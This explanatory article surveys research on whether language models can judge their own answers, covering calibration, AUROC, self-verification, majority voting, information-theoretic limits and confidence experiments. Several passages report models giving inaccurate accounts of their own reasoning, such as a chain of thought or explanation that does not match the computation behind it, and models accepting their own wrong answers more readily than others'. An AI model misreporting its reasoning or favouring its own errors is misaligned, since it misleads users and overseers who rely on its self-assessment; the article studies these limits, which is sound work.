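# Can language models judge the reliability of their own reasoning?

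## What it means for a model to judge its own reasoning

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question and then judge its own answer. A user can ask how sure it is, whether its solution is right, or whether it can find and fix its own mistake. These are all forms of self-assessment, which means any judgment a model makes, in words, numbers or behaviour, about whether its own answer or reasoning is right. Self-assessment matters most when nobody else is checking. A user who cannot judge a medical or legal answer has little else to rely on, and software that runs a model unattended needs a rule for when to accept a result and when to call in a person.

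Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models could estimate fairly well which of their own answers were right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models could not correct their own reasoning, and that accuracy usually fell when they tried. These results seem hard to reconcile, since a model that can identify its wrong answers should be able to improve on them. The outcome depends largely on whether the second look adds information that the first attempt lacked or repeats the same error.

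### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that developers adjust during training until the network predicts text well. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls the draw. When it is near zero, the most likely token is almost always chosen. At higher settings, less likely tokens come up more often, and the same question can get different answers on different runs.

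Every token in a finished answer had a probability when the software drew it. Researchers can average the logarithms of these probabilities and use the result as a measure of confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses such averages as a baseline for the confidence that a model states in words.

Models do better on many problems if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about an invented people, 30% of whom own a television. Of those owners, 24% have at least four televisions, and the model is asked what share of the whole population has at least four. It writes that it needs 24% of 30%, multiplies 0.3 by 0.24, gets 7.2% and picks that option.

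At first, users got models to reason step by step by prompting them to, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts. Developers now train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits a good part of recent progress in mathematics, coding and science to systems that spend extra computation on intermediate steps. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, an automatic check rewards the good ones, and training makes similar text more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this process for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model. Its developers rewarded only correct final answers and proper formatting, and during training the model began to interrupt its own solutions with remarks such as "Wait, let me reconsider". The reward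 did not measure whether these interruptions had found real errors.

### The written steps and the computation behind them

A chain of thought may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network computes a rough total while another works out the last digit, and the two combine into 95. If a user asks how it did the sum, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

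Lanham and colleagues measured how much the answers of a 175-billion-parameter model depend on its written steps. They cut each chain of thought short after every sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. The full chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar split in two much stronger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to predict the final answer from partway through the chain of thought. They also had another language model predict the answer from the text alone. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the final answer near the start, long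 before it was clear from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two predictors improved at nearly the same pace for DeepSeek-R1 and at somewhat less similar paces for GPT-OSS.

Errors planted in the text have more effect on hard problems too. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains of thought that had led Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, to the right answer. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. When they changed numbers or operations, the final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on grade-school word problems and 64.5% on harder multistep arithmetic. On the easy problems, the model mostly continued as though the error were not there.

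A model that rereads its reasoning checks the written steps, which may not be what produced its answer. On an easy question, it may find an error that had no effect on the answer, or find no fault in an argument the answer never depended on. On a hard question, the answer depends more on the written steps, so checking them can catch more errors that affect it, although a wrong step also tends to make later steps wrong.

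### Four ways to get an assessment

Suppose a model has answered the television question with 7.2%. The most direct way to get its assessment is to ask for the probability that the answer is right. The model's reply, in words or digits, is its stated confidence. Some researchers ask for it along with the answer, while others show the model a proposed answer and ask how likely it is to be true. Stated confidence differs from token probability, which researchers read from the network without asking the model. Studies disagree about which is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the better one can change with the choice of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

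Agreement across samples can be used to estimate confidence without asking the model how confident it is. The software runs the same prompt, say, 20 times. If 17 runs end in 7.2%, then 7.2% becomes the final answer and 85% can serve as the confidence. Researchers call this self-consistency. The scale is coarse (20 runs give steps of 5 percentage points), and the method measures only how stable an answer is, so an error that the model makes on every run gets 100% confidence.

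In self-verification, the model receives the question and the finished answer and labels the answer right or wrong, often after writing a new chain of thought.

Self-correction requires more than judgment, because the model must review its answer and then write another. It can fail because the model misjudges the first answer or because it can't write a better one. Huang and colleagues call self-correction intrinsic when the model gets no outside help. External feedback, such as a failed test run, a search result or an error from a proof checker, gives the model new information, so a successful revision is partly due to the tool.

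### Calibration and discrimination

A model that gets 700 of 1,000 answers right and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches the share of answers that are right. But its confidence scores can't identify any of the errors. They don't help a user decide which answers to double-check, because the 300 wrong answers have the same score as the 700 right ones.

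This model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model can also have discrimination without calibration. For example, a model with 70% accuracy might give 99% confidence to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one. It would be badly overconfident, with an average confidence of about 98%, but a user who rejected every answer below 97% would catch every error.

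The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, given one right answer and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. The 1,000 answers make 700 × 300 = 210,000 possible pairs. A model that always reports 70% confidence ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The overconfident model gives the right answer higher confidence in every pair and scores 1. Without ties, an AUROC of 0.8 means that 168,000 of the 210,000 bets win.

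AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so stretching or squeezing the whole scale changes calibration but not AUROC. This makes poor calibration fairly easy to fix, given a batch of answers with known outcomes. Rescaling can't fix poor discrimination, because it leaves wrongly ordered answers in the same order.

When a model's confidence only moderately separates its right answers from its wrong ones, withholding low-confidence answers also removes many right ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that published AUROC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, and had it withhold its least confident answers. To reduce the error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers as well. At an AUROC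 of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28% of them, and the share fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

Verdicts of right or wrong don't provide a scale for ranking answers, so researchers count a verifier's mistakes separately for right and wrong answers. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts as right. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it marks as wrong. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 answers, 700 of them right, and accepts 630 of the right ones and 180 of the wrong ones. Its false rejection rate is 10% and its false acceptance rate is 60%. It gives the correct verdict on 750 answers, only 50 more than a verifier that accepted everything.

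For this reason Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, prefer to measure verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the solver's accuracy without it. In the example, 630 of the 810 accepted answers are right, about 78%, for a gain of 8 points. A verifier that accepts every answer has a gain of zero. Overall verdict accuracy also doesn't show whether the mistakes fall mostly on right answers or wrong ones. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models checking their own answers to questions about medical images, the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

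### What a self-check has to beat

A model might score well on these measures without examining its answer. For example, it could get a decent AUROC by giving lower confidence to questions that look hard. A self-check adds independent signal only if it does better than the information available without it: the accuracy rate, the difficulty of the question, the token probabilities and the judgment of another model. A self-check that does no better gives no reason to trust the answer more than those sources justify, but it may still be useful when they are unavailable. Many commercial models, for instance, do not reveal their token probabilities, so a stated confidence that only repeats them may still help users.

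Of the four, the accuracy rate is the lowest bar. Constant confidence matches it, and so does a verifier that accepts everything.

Question difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Kadavath and colleagues noted that a model they had trained to predict its own success might only be learning how hard questions are in general. Models do tend to fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared three small models from different developers and found that any two of them were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Any method that detects difficulty will therefore predict the success of all three. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make the related argument that a model's description of its internal states is evidence of introspection only if nobody could recover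 that description from the input alone. They re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations, and found that a simple classifier with access only to the input did as well or better.

Stated confidence has so far added little to token probabilities as a predictor of whether a model's answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) put both signals into one statistical model to predict which multiple-choice answers were right. The four models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered without a chain of thought. Token probabilities alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the two signals could explain together, depending on the model and the question set. Stated confidence contributed a median of about 2% that was not already in the token probabilities. The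 comparison is harder to interpret with a chain of thought, because once the text reads "so the answer is 7.2%", the matching option is likely to have a probability close to 1, whether or not the calculation was right.

Comparing a model's judgment of itself with another model's judgment of it tests whether self-assessment draws on anything private. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, imagine a patient who reads a thermometer that somebody else has used on him and correctly reports a fever. Anyone in the room could have made the same report. By their definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. To test this, they had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence and then judge whether their own sampling temperature was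 high or low. After being asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered high, whatever the true setting, and they judged their own temperature no better than that of other models.

The evidence is more mixed on whether a model can predict the correctness of its own answers better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, when trained to predict which exam questions a model would answer correctly, did about as well for each other as for themselves. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the models' shared difficulty with some questions was hiding a real difference. They trained probes on each model's activations and compared them on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations predicted its success on factual questions about 5% better than another model's did, but the researchers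 found no such advantage in mathematics.

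## What theory says a self-check can add

A model that checks its own answer without outside help has only the question, its weights and the text it has already written. That text also came from the question and the weights, apart from the random draws that picked each token. A self-check therefore seems to have no new information to use, and information theory can turn this argument into a proof.

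### Why a closed loop gains no information

The proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If each step in a chain draws only on the output of the step before it, later outputs can't contain more information about the original than earlier ones did.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) applies the theorem to models that train on their own output. Let P be a model's parameters and X the ability it is supposed to acquire. The model generates practice data from P, and training on that data gives new parameters P′. If neither step uses any signal about X beyond what P already holds, then I(P′; X) ≤ I(P; X), where I is mutual information. Random sampling doesn't help, because the noise is independent of X. New data or a check against the true answers would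 break the assumption, so the model could then gain information about X.

The same reasoning applies to a single answer. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theory of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, proves that no series of checks on the same evidence can be more accurate than the best possible decision from that evidence. Asking a model to check its work five times does not raise this limit.

### Why a second computation can help anyway

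The ceiling is what someone with unlimited computation could work out, and a model's first attempt may fall far short of it. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes, so in information-theoretic terms, the number already contains all the information needed to identify them. Finding them takes some work, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that classical information theory is misleading here because it assumes observers with unlimited computation. For example, AlphaZero reached superhuman play from only the rules of a game and a short learning algorithm. By the classical measures it learned little or nothing, since the rules and the algorithm are both simple to describe. They propose a different measure, epiplexity, which counts the structure that an observer with limited computation can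 extract from data, and which computation alone can increase. This is consistent with the inequality. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains that more computation can improve access to information already in the inputs, but only a new observation or an independent check can add to that information.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to language models. A model can easily compute the probability of a finished answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but finding its most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Choosing the most likely token at every step can miss that answer. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After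 A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.06. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. A model that starts with A because it is the more likely first token misses an answer six times as likely as any that starts with A.

Huang, Block and colleagues tested the idea by drawing 50 responses per question from seven models on six tasks and keeping the response to which the model gave the highest probability. This often did better than choosing the most likely token at every step. The method depends on the model giving right answers a higher probability than wrong ones, as Phi3.5-Mini, a small open model, did on competition mathematics. If a model gives its highest probability to a misconception, the method will return that misconception more reliably.

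### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a formal measure of how much easier a model finds checking than solving. Let J(f) be the average score of a model f, such as its accuracy. A verifier g rates each of f's answers, and a rule turns the ratings into weights, for example 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Reweighting f's answers to each question gives a new distribution, written here as f[g]. The generation-verification gap is the improvement in the score:

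gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

In self-verification, f and g are the same model. The gap is positive if, on each question, the verifier tends to give right answers more weight than wrong ones. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer to a question, because the verifier has no alternatives to choose from. It is also zero if the verifier gives all answers to a question equal weight, so a verifier that distinguishes only hard questions from easy ones has no gap. Because a model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point, Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible on that question.

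The researchers expected a self-check to add almost nothing when the task is to recall a fact. A model either learned the fact in training or didn't, and judging a proposed answer draws on the same memory as producing one. They tested this on 3,610 factual questions with four sizes of the open model Qwen-2. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, got 41% right, and selecting among its answers by its own ratings changed its accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points.

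Sudoku is the opposite case in theory. Solving puzzles of arbitrary size is NP-hard, while checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeats in its rows, columns and boxes. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% and gained 17 points by selecting among its own answers, but the 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing. Among the models tested, only the largest, with about 70 billion parameters, benefited. An easy check helps only if the model can carry it out, and Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but few checked Sudoku grids.

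Training can also shrink the gap. When they repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models themselves had accepted, the gap on grade-school word problems fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at all four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. They also measured variety in the smallest model, and found that a large batch of its attempts became less likely to contain even one right answer. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe this levelling off with equations in which the gap drives improvement, so progress slows as the gap closes. They assume this relationship and fit it to training runs rather than deriving it from how networks learn.

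### What a right-or-wrong verdict is worth

Suppose a solver is right with probability p. A verifier accepts a share β of its right answers and a share α of its wrong ones, so α is the false acceptance rate. Out of all the answers, a share pβ are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)α are wrong and accepted. The accuracy of the accepted answers, which statisticians call precision, is therefore

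precision = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

and the verifier gain is precision minus p.

If 600 of 1,000 answers are right, a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers will accept 540 of them. With a false acceptance rate of 70%, it also accepts 280 of the 400 wrong answers, so 540 of the 820 accepted answers are right. That is about 66%, a gain of 6 points over the original 60%. With a false acceptance rate of 30%, it accepts only 120 wrong answers, so 540 of 660 are right, which is about 82%, a gain of 22 points.

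Aksu writes the same formula in terms of odds, where acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by β/α. Here the odds start at 600 to 400, or 1.5. The verifier with the 30% false acceptance rate has a ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3, which raises the odds to 4.5, a probability of 82%. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at equal rates has a ratio of 1, so its acceptance leaves the odds unchanged, however strict it is.

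A second check multiplies the odds again, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. An independent check as good as the first would raise the odds to 13.5 to 1, an accuracy of about 93%. If the second check always gave the same verdict as the first, accuracy would stay at 82%.

Lu and colleagues chose this measure because it predicts what happens if a solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. They tested the prediction on 144 solver-verifier pairs, and it matched the real improvement better with ten attempts per question than with three.

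The prediction is exact for repeated attempts at one question, but it can be wrong for a mixture of questions. If half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 30% right, overall accuracy is again 60%. A verifier that accepts every answer to the easy questions and hardly any to the hard ones has a precision of nearly 90%, and so a gain of almost 30 points. Yet it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on any single question, so trying again until it accepts an answer would not improve the answers. It has verifier gain but no generation-verification gap, though it could still help a user decide which answers to trust.

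### What repeated votes are worth

Self-consistency treats a model's samples as votes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries that decide by majority. Its modern form, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that there are two possible answers and that voters are right independently of one another, each with the same probability, which is above one half. The majority then becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) number of voters grows, and the probability approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101.

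If each independent vote has a 60% chance of being right, the share of right votes in a large group settles close to 60%, which is a majority. When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than each of the wrong ones. A model that is right 40% of the time can therefore still benefit from voting if its errors are scattered across different wrong answers.

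Independence is the fragile assumption. Jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they all heard the same misleading witness. Samples from one model share its weights, its training data and the wording of the question. If whether one vote is right has an average correlation of γ with whether another is, then n votes are only as steady as a smaller number of independent ones:

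effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

At a correlation of 0.1, 20 votes count as about 7 independent votes and 100 count as about 9. No number of votes counts as more than 10, because the formula approaches 1/γ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reaches the same limit by showing that the share of correct votes keeps some variance however many models vote. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates a majority's accuracy from the effective number of votes, using a normal curve. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of ten effective votes is right about 74% of the time, while a majority of independent votes approaches certainty as their number grows.

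But "effective votes" measures only how steady the vote is. Whether the majority ends up right depends on something else, which is easiest to see with samples from one model. On any one question, the samples really are independent draws. They look correlated across a set of questions because the model does well on some and badly on others. Aksu proves that, with two possible answers and enough votes, the share of questions on which the majority is wrong approaches the share on which a single vote is right less than half the time. (The theorem leaves out questions on which the chance is exactly one half.)

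In this example, every question has two possible answers. The earlier model, which is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, has 60% accuracy with one sample per question. With enough samples, the majority is right on all the easy questions and wrong on all the hard ones, so accuracy falls to 50%. A model that is right 65% of the time on half the questions and 55% on the rest also averages 60%, and its votes are still slightly correlated, but its majority converges on the right answer to every question. Correlation makes voting converge more slowly, but it causes errors that more samples can't fix only where it pushes the chance of a right vote below one half.

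The encyclopedia describes a tension between independence and competence. Votes are independent once the analysis accounts for everything the voters share, but in some situations, such as a trial with a convincing liar, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

Users see only the votes, so a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). Five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time are all wrong 1% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, they would all be wrong 40% of the time. Using different models doesn't guarantee independence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority vote of nine model judges was 72% accurate, while the theory for independent votes predicted about 94%.

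### What the impossibility theorems prove

Two recent theorems sound like proofs that self-assessment can't work. Both are much narrower than that.

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a limit on estimating a model's calibration error without knowing which answers are right. Calibration error is the average distance between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The estimator may use the questions, the confidences and any other signal from the model, including repeated samples and internal activations. For any such estimator, there is a case in which its expected error is at least min(L, 1)/2, where L limits how sharply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. When L is 1 or more, the worst-case expected error is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

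The proof considers a model that gives 100% confidence to everything. The model might always be right, with a calibration error of 0, or always be wrong, with an error of 1. Without the true answers, these two cases look identical, so an estimator must report the same number for both. The best estimate is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in either case. More samples don't help, and neither does using a more capable model as the judge if it also lacks the true answers.

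This claim concerns calibration in the worst case, so confidence may still carry information about single answers. In Wang's data from three models on MMLU exam questions, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. Confidence was a much poorer guide to the size of the calibration error, and for two of the three models that relationship was not statistically significant. A model's confidence can therefore rank its answers well without showing that the answers it gives 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time. Rescaling that confidence requires marked answers from outside the model.

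The other theorem concerns systems that rewrite themselves. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) represent an agent as a computer program that may run forever. In the simplest version, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. An automatic gate receives the current program and a proposed replacement, and must always either accept or reject the replacement. Moser, Frolov and colleagues prove that no gate can accept every replacement with a higher score and reject all the others.

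The proof constructs a replacement program that contains the gate's own code. The replacement runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The current program scores 0, so the gate either accepts a program that is no better or rejects an improvement. Gates that use randomness have the same problem, even if they are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

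The impossibility disappears when evaluation has limits. If the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, each produced within a time limit, the gate can run them all and pick one that scores higher. The trick replacement no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the time allowed, so it scores 0. A model checking a finished solution within a token limit is in a very different setting from that of the theorem. Moser and colleagues add that their results don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings, and don't apply to gates that consult a person.

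Limits restore guarantees only for the score the gate can measure. Moser and colleagues give an example, applied here to 100 tasks. The first program solves all 100, but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. This raises the measured score by 1, so by that measure the gate is right to accept it. After 50 updates, the measured score is 50, but the number of tasks the program can solve without a time limit has fallen from 100 to 50.

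### The quantity that theory leaves open

The formula for verifier gain works for any false acceptance rate, but the rate itself can't be derived from theory. For a self-check, this rate is how often the model accepts its own wrong answers, which may differ from how often it accepts another model's wrong answers. If the flaw in the model's knowledge that caused an error also makes the error look right, the check will miss it. Even a mediocre check can help if the model's errors in checking have different causes from its errors in answering.

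*Verification Mirage*, a study of questions about medical images, had six models judge the same set of wrong answers without knowing which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, it found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it.

In the earlier example, the solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of another model's wrong ones. With those ratios, the verifier would accept about 50% of its own wrong answers at the low end of the range and about 79% at the high end. The gain would shrink from 22 points to 13 at the low end and 3 at the high end. The mathematics doesn't determine where a given model falls in that range on a given task, so researchers have to measure how strongly the solver's and verifier's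 errors are correlated.

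## Experiments that ask the model how confident it is

The easiest way to test a model's self-assessment is to ask how confident it is in many answers and compare its replies with an answer key. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 with four sizes of language model, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Nearly all their experiments used models that had been pretrained to predict ordinary text but not yet trained further to act as assistants.

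### Asking whether an answer is true

The researchers began with multiple-choice questions, because the probability a model gives to each lettered option can serve as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, and calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. Calibration also depended on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model seemed biased against choosing it. To use that option correctly, a model must judge whether any of the listed answers is right instead of only comparing them.

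Open questions have no options to compare, so the researchers turned each answer into a true-or-false question. The model answered at temperature 1. In a new prompt, the researchers then showed it the question and its answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "(A)". The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, filling in a missing word in a passage, grade-school word problems and short computer programs.

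Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was near 50% for most answers and poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. Adding examples improved AUROC less, so they seem to have helped the model choose suitable probabilities more than they helped it tell right answers from wrong ones. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this difference grew with model size.

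Models of every size had more trouble telling whether an answer was right when they had written it themselves than when a smaller model had. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the line between what it accepts and what it rejects, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

Judgments improved when the prompt also listed five answers the model had sampled for the same question. For example, a prompt asking whether "James Monroe" was the third president of the United States might also list James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and Thomas Jefferson (twice). The list shows how much the model's answers vary. Including it helped a lot on short answers and less on programs and word problems.

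### Predicting success from the question alone

The other method, P(IK), short for "the probability that I know", estimates from the question alone how likely the model is to answer correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each training question and counted how many were right. They then added an output to the network and trained the whole model to predict this success rate. After training on trivia alone, the largest model was well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.86.

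The table gives the AUROC of the 52-billion-parameter model on each kind of task. Neither version trained on grade-school word problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing words | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Grade-school word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

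The trivia-trained model ranked arithmetic problems well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but on missing-word questions its ranking was not much better than guessing. Its calibration transferred even less well. It gave low confidence scores to nearly all the missing-word questions and was mostly underconfident on the other new tasks. Broader training made it overconfident on word problems instead.

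P(IK) did depend on information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Hints for word problems also raised P(IK), though incorrect hints raised it less than correct ones.

### What post-training does to confidence

Most people use models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested such models and found their token probabilities very poorly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which makes the probabilities less extreme, largely fixed the problem on three tests. The training had made the models' confidence too extreme, but it still carried information about which answers were likely to be correct.

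OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed a similar loss of calibration. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), citing that report in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, write that the model's calibration error on some of the MMLU exam questions was only 0.7% before RLHF, and that its token probabilities were poorly calibrated afterwards. They explain that the training objective is not a proper scoring rule, which a forecaster can maximize only by giving honest probabilities. If people prefer one answer even slightly, the model gains reward by producing it nearly every time.

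Asking the model to state its confidence avoids some of this damage. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on trivia, science questions and questions about common misconceptions. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. This is compatible with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence adds little to token probabilities, because confidence can be better calibrated without being better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

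*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) evaluated ways of eliciting confidence, and researchers have since studied the choice of prompt in its own right. Mei and colleagues tried four prompts on reasoning models. They asked the model to give an answer and a confidence directly, to analyze the question step by step first, to give a confidence at every step, or to give its five best guesses with a confidence in each. The choice of prompt made little difference on average, perhaps because reasoning models already work through a question before answering.

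Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, returned to token probabilities with a simpler version of P(True). After the model answers, a prompt asks whether the answer is correct and allows only "yes" or "no". Confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The method needs only one extra token and no solved examples. On five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, its AUROC was 0.69 to 0.80 on grade-school word problems and 0.75 to 0.86 on trivia.

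However, the confidences were mostly close to 0 or 1, so they gave little information about degrees of certainty. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B looked up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%.

Xie and colleagues blame reinforcement learning for these extremes, but their training runs are weak evidence for this. After further reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B had an average AUROC of 0.81 on seven tasks, the same as before, and its calibration error fell from 16% to 14%. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what the first round did.

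### The dispute over long reasoning

A long chain of thought could give a model more evidence about its answer, or only a longer argument for it. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six open reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base networks, each with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered questions and placed their confidence in one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence. (The published tables give identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, so the exact count is doubtful, but the other models show much the same pattern.)

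Higher accuracy doesn't explain the whole gain. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart but had a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues edited the chains of thought of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked for its confidence again. Removing the passages where the model explored alternatives or backtracked raised its calibration error on trivia from 4% to 16% and lowered its AUROC from 0.78 to 0.73. Removing hedges such as "maybe" also hurt calibration, but raised AUROC to 0.84. Without the hedges, the model gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers given 95% were usually right.

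Mei and colleagues found less encouraging results with four reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. On hard questions, stated confidence was typically above 85%, even for wrong answers. Gemini's calibration error rose almost exactly in line with its error rate across tests, as it would if its confidence stayed about the same on all of them. Claude's confidence adjusted better from test to test.

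They then ran Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly, while calibration error rose much more. On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

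That last comparison includes only wrong answers, so calibration error equals average confidence, and any increase in confidence raises it. Confidence might have risen at least as much on right answers, in which case the models would have been no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

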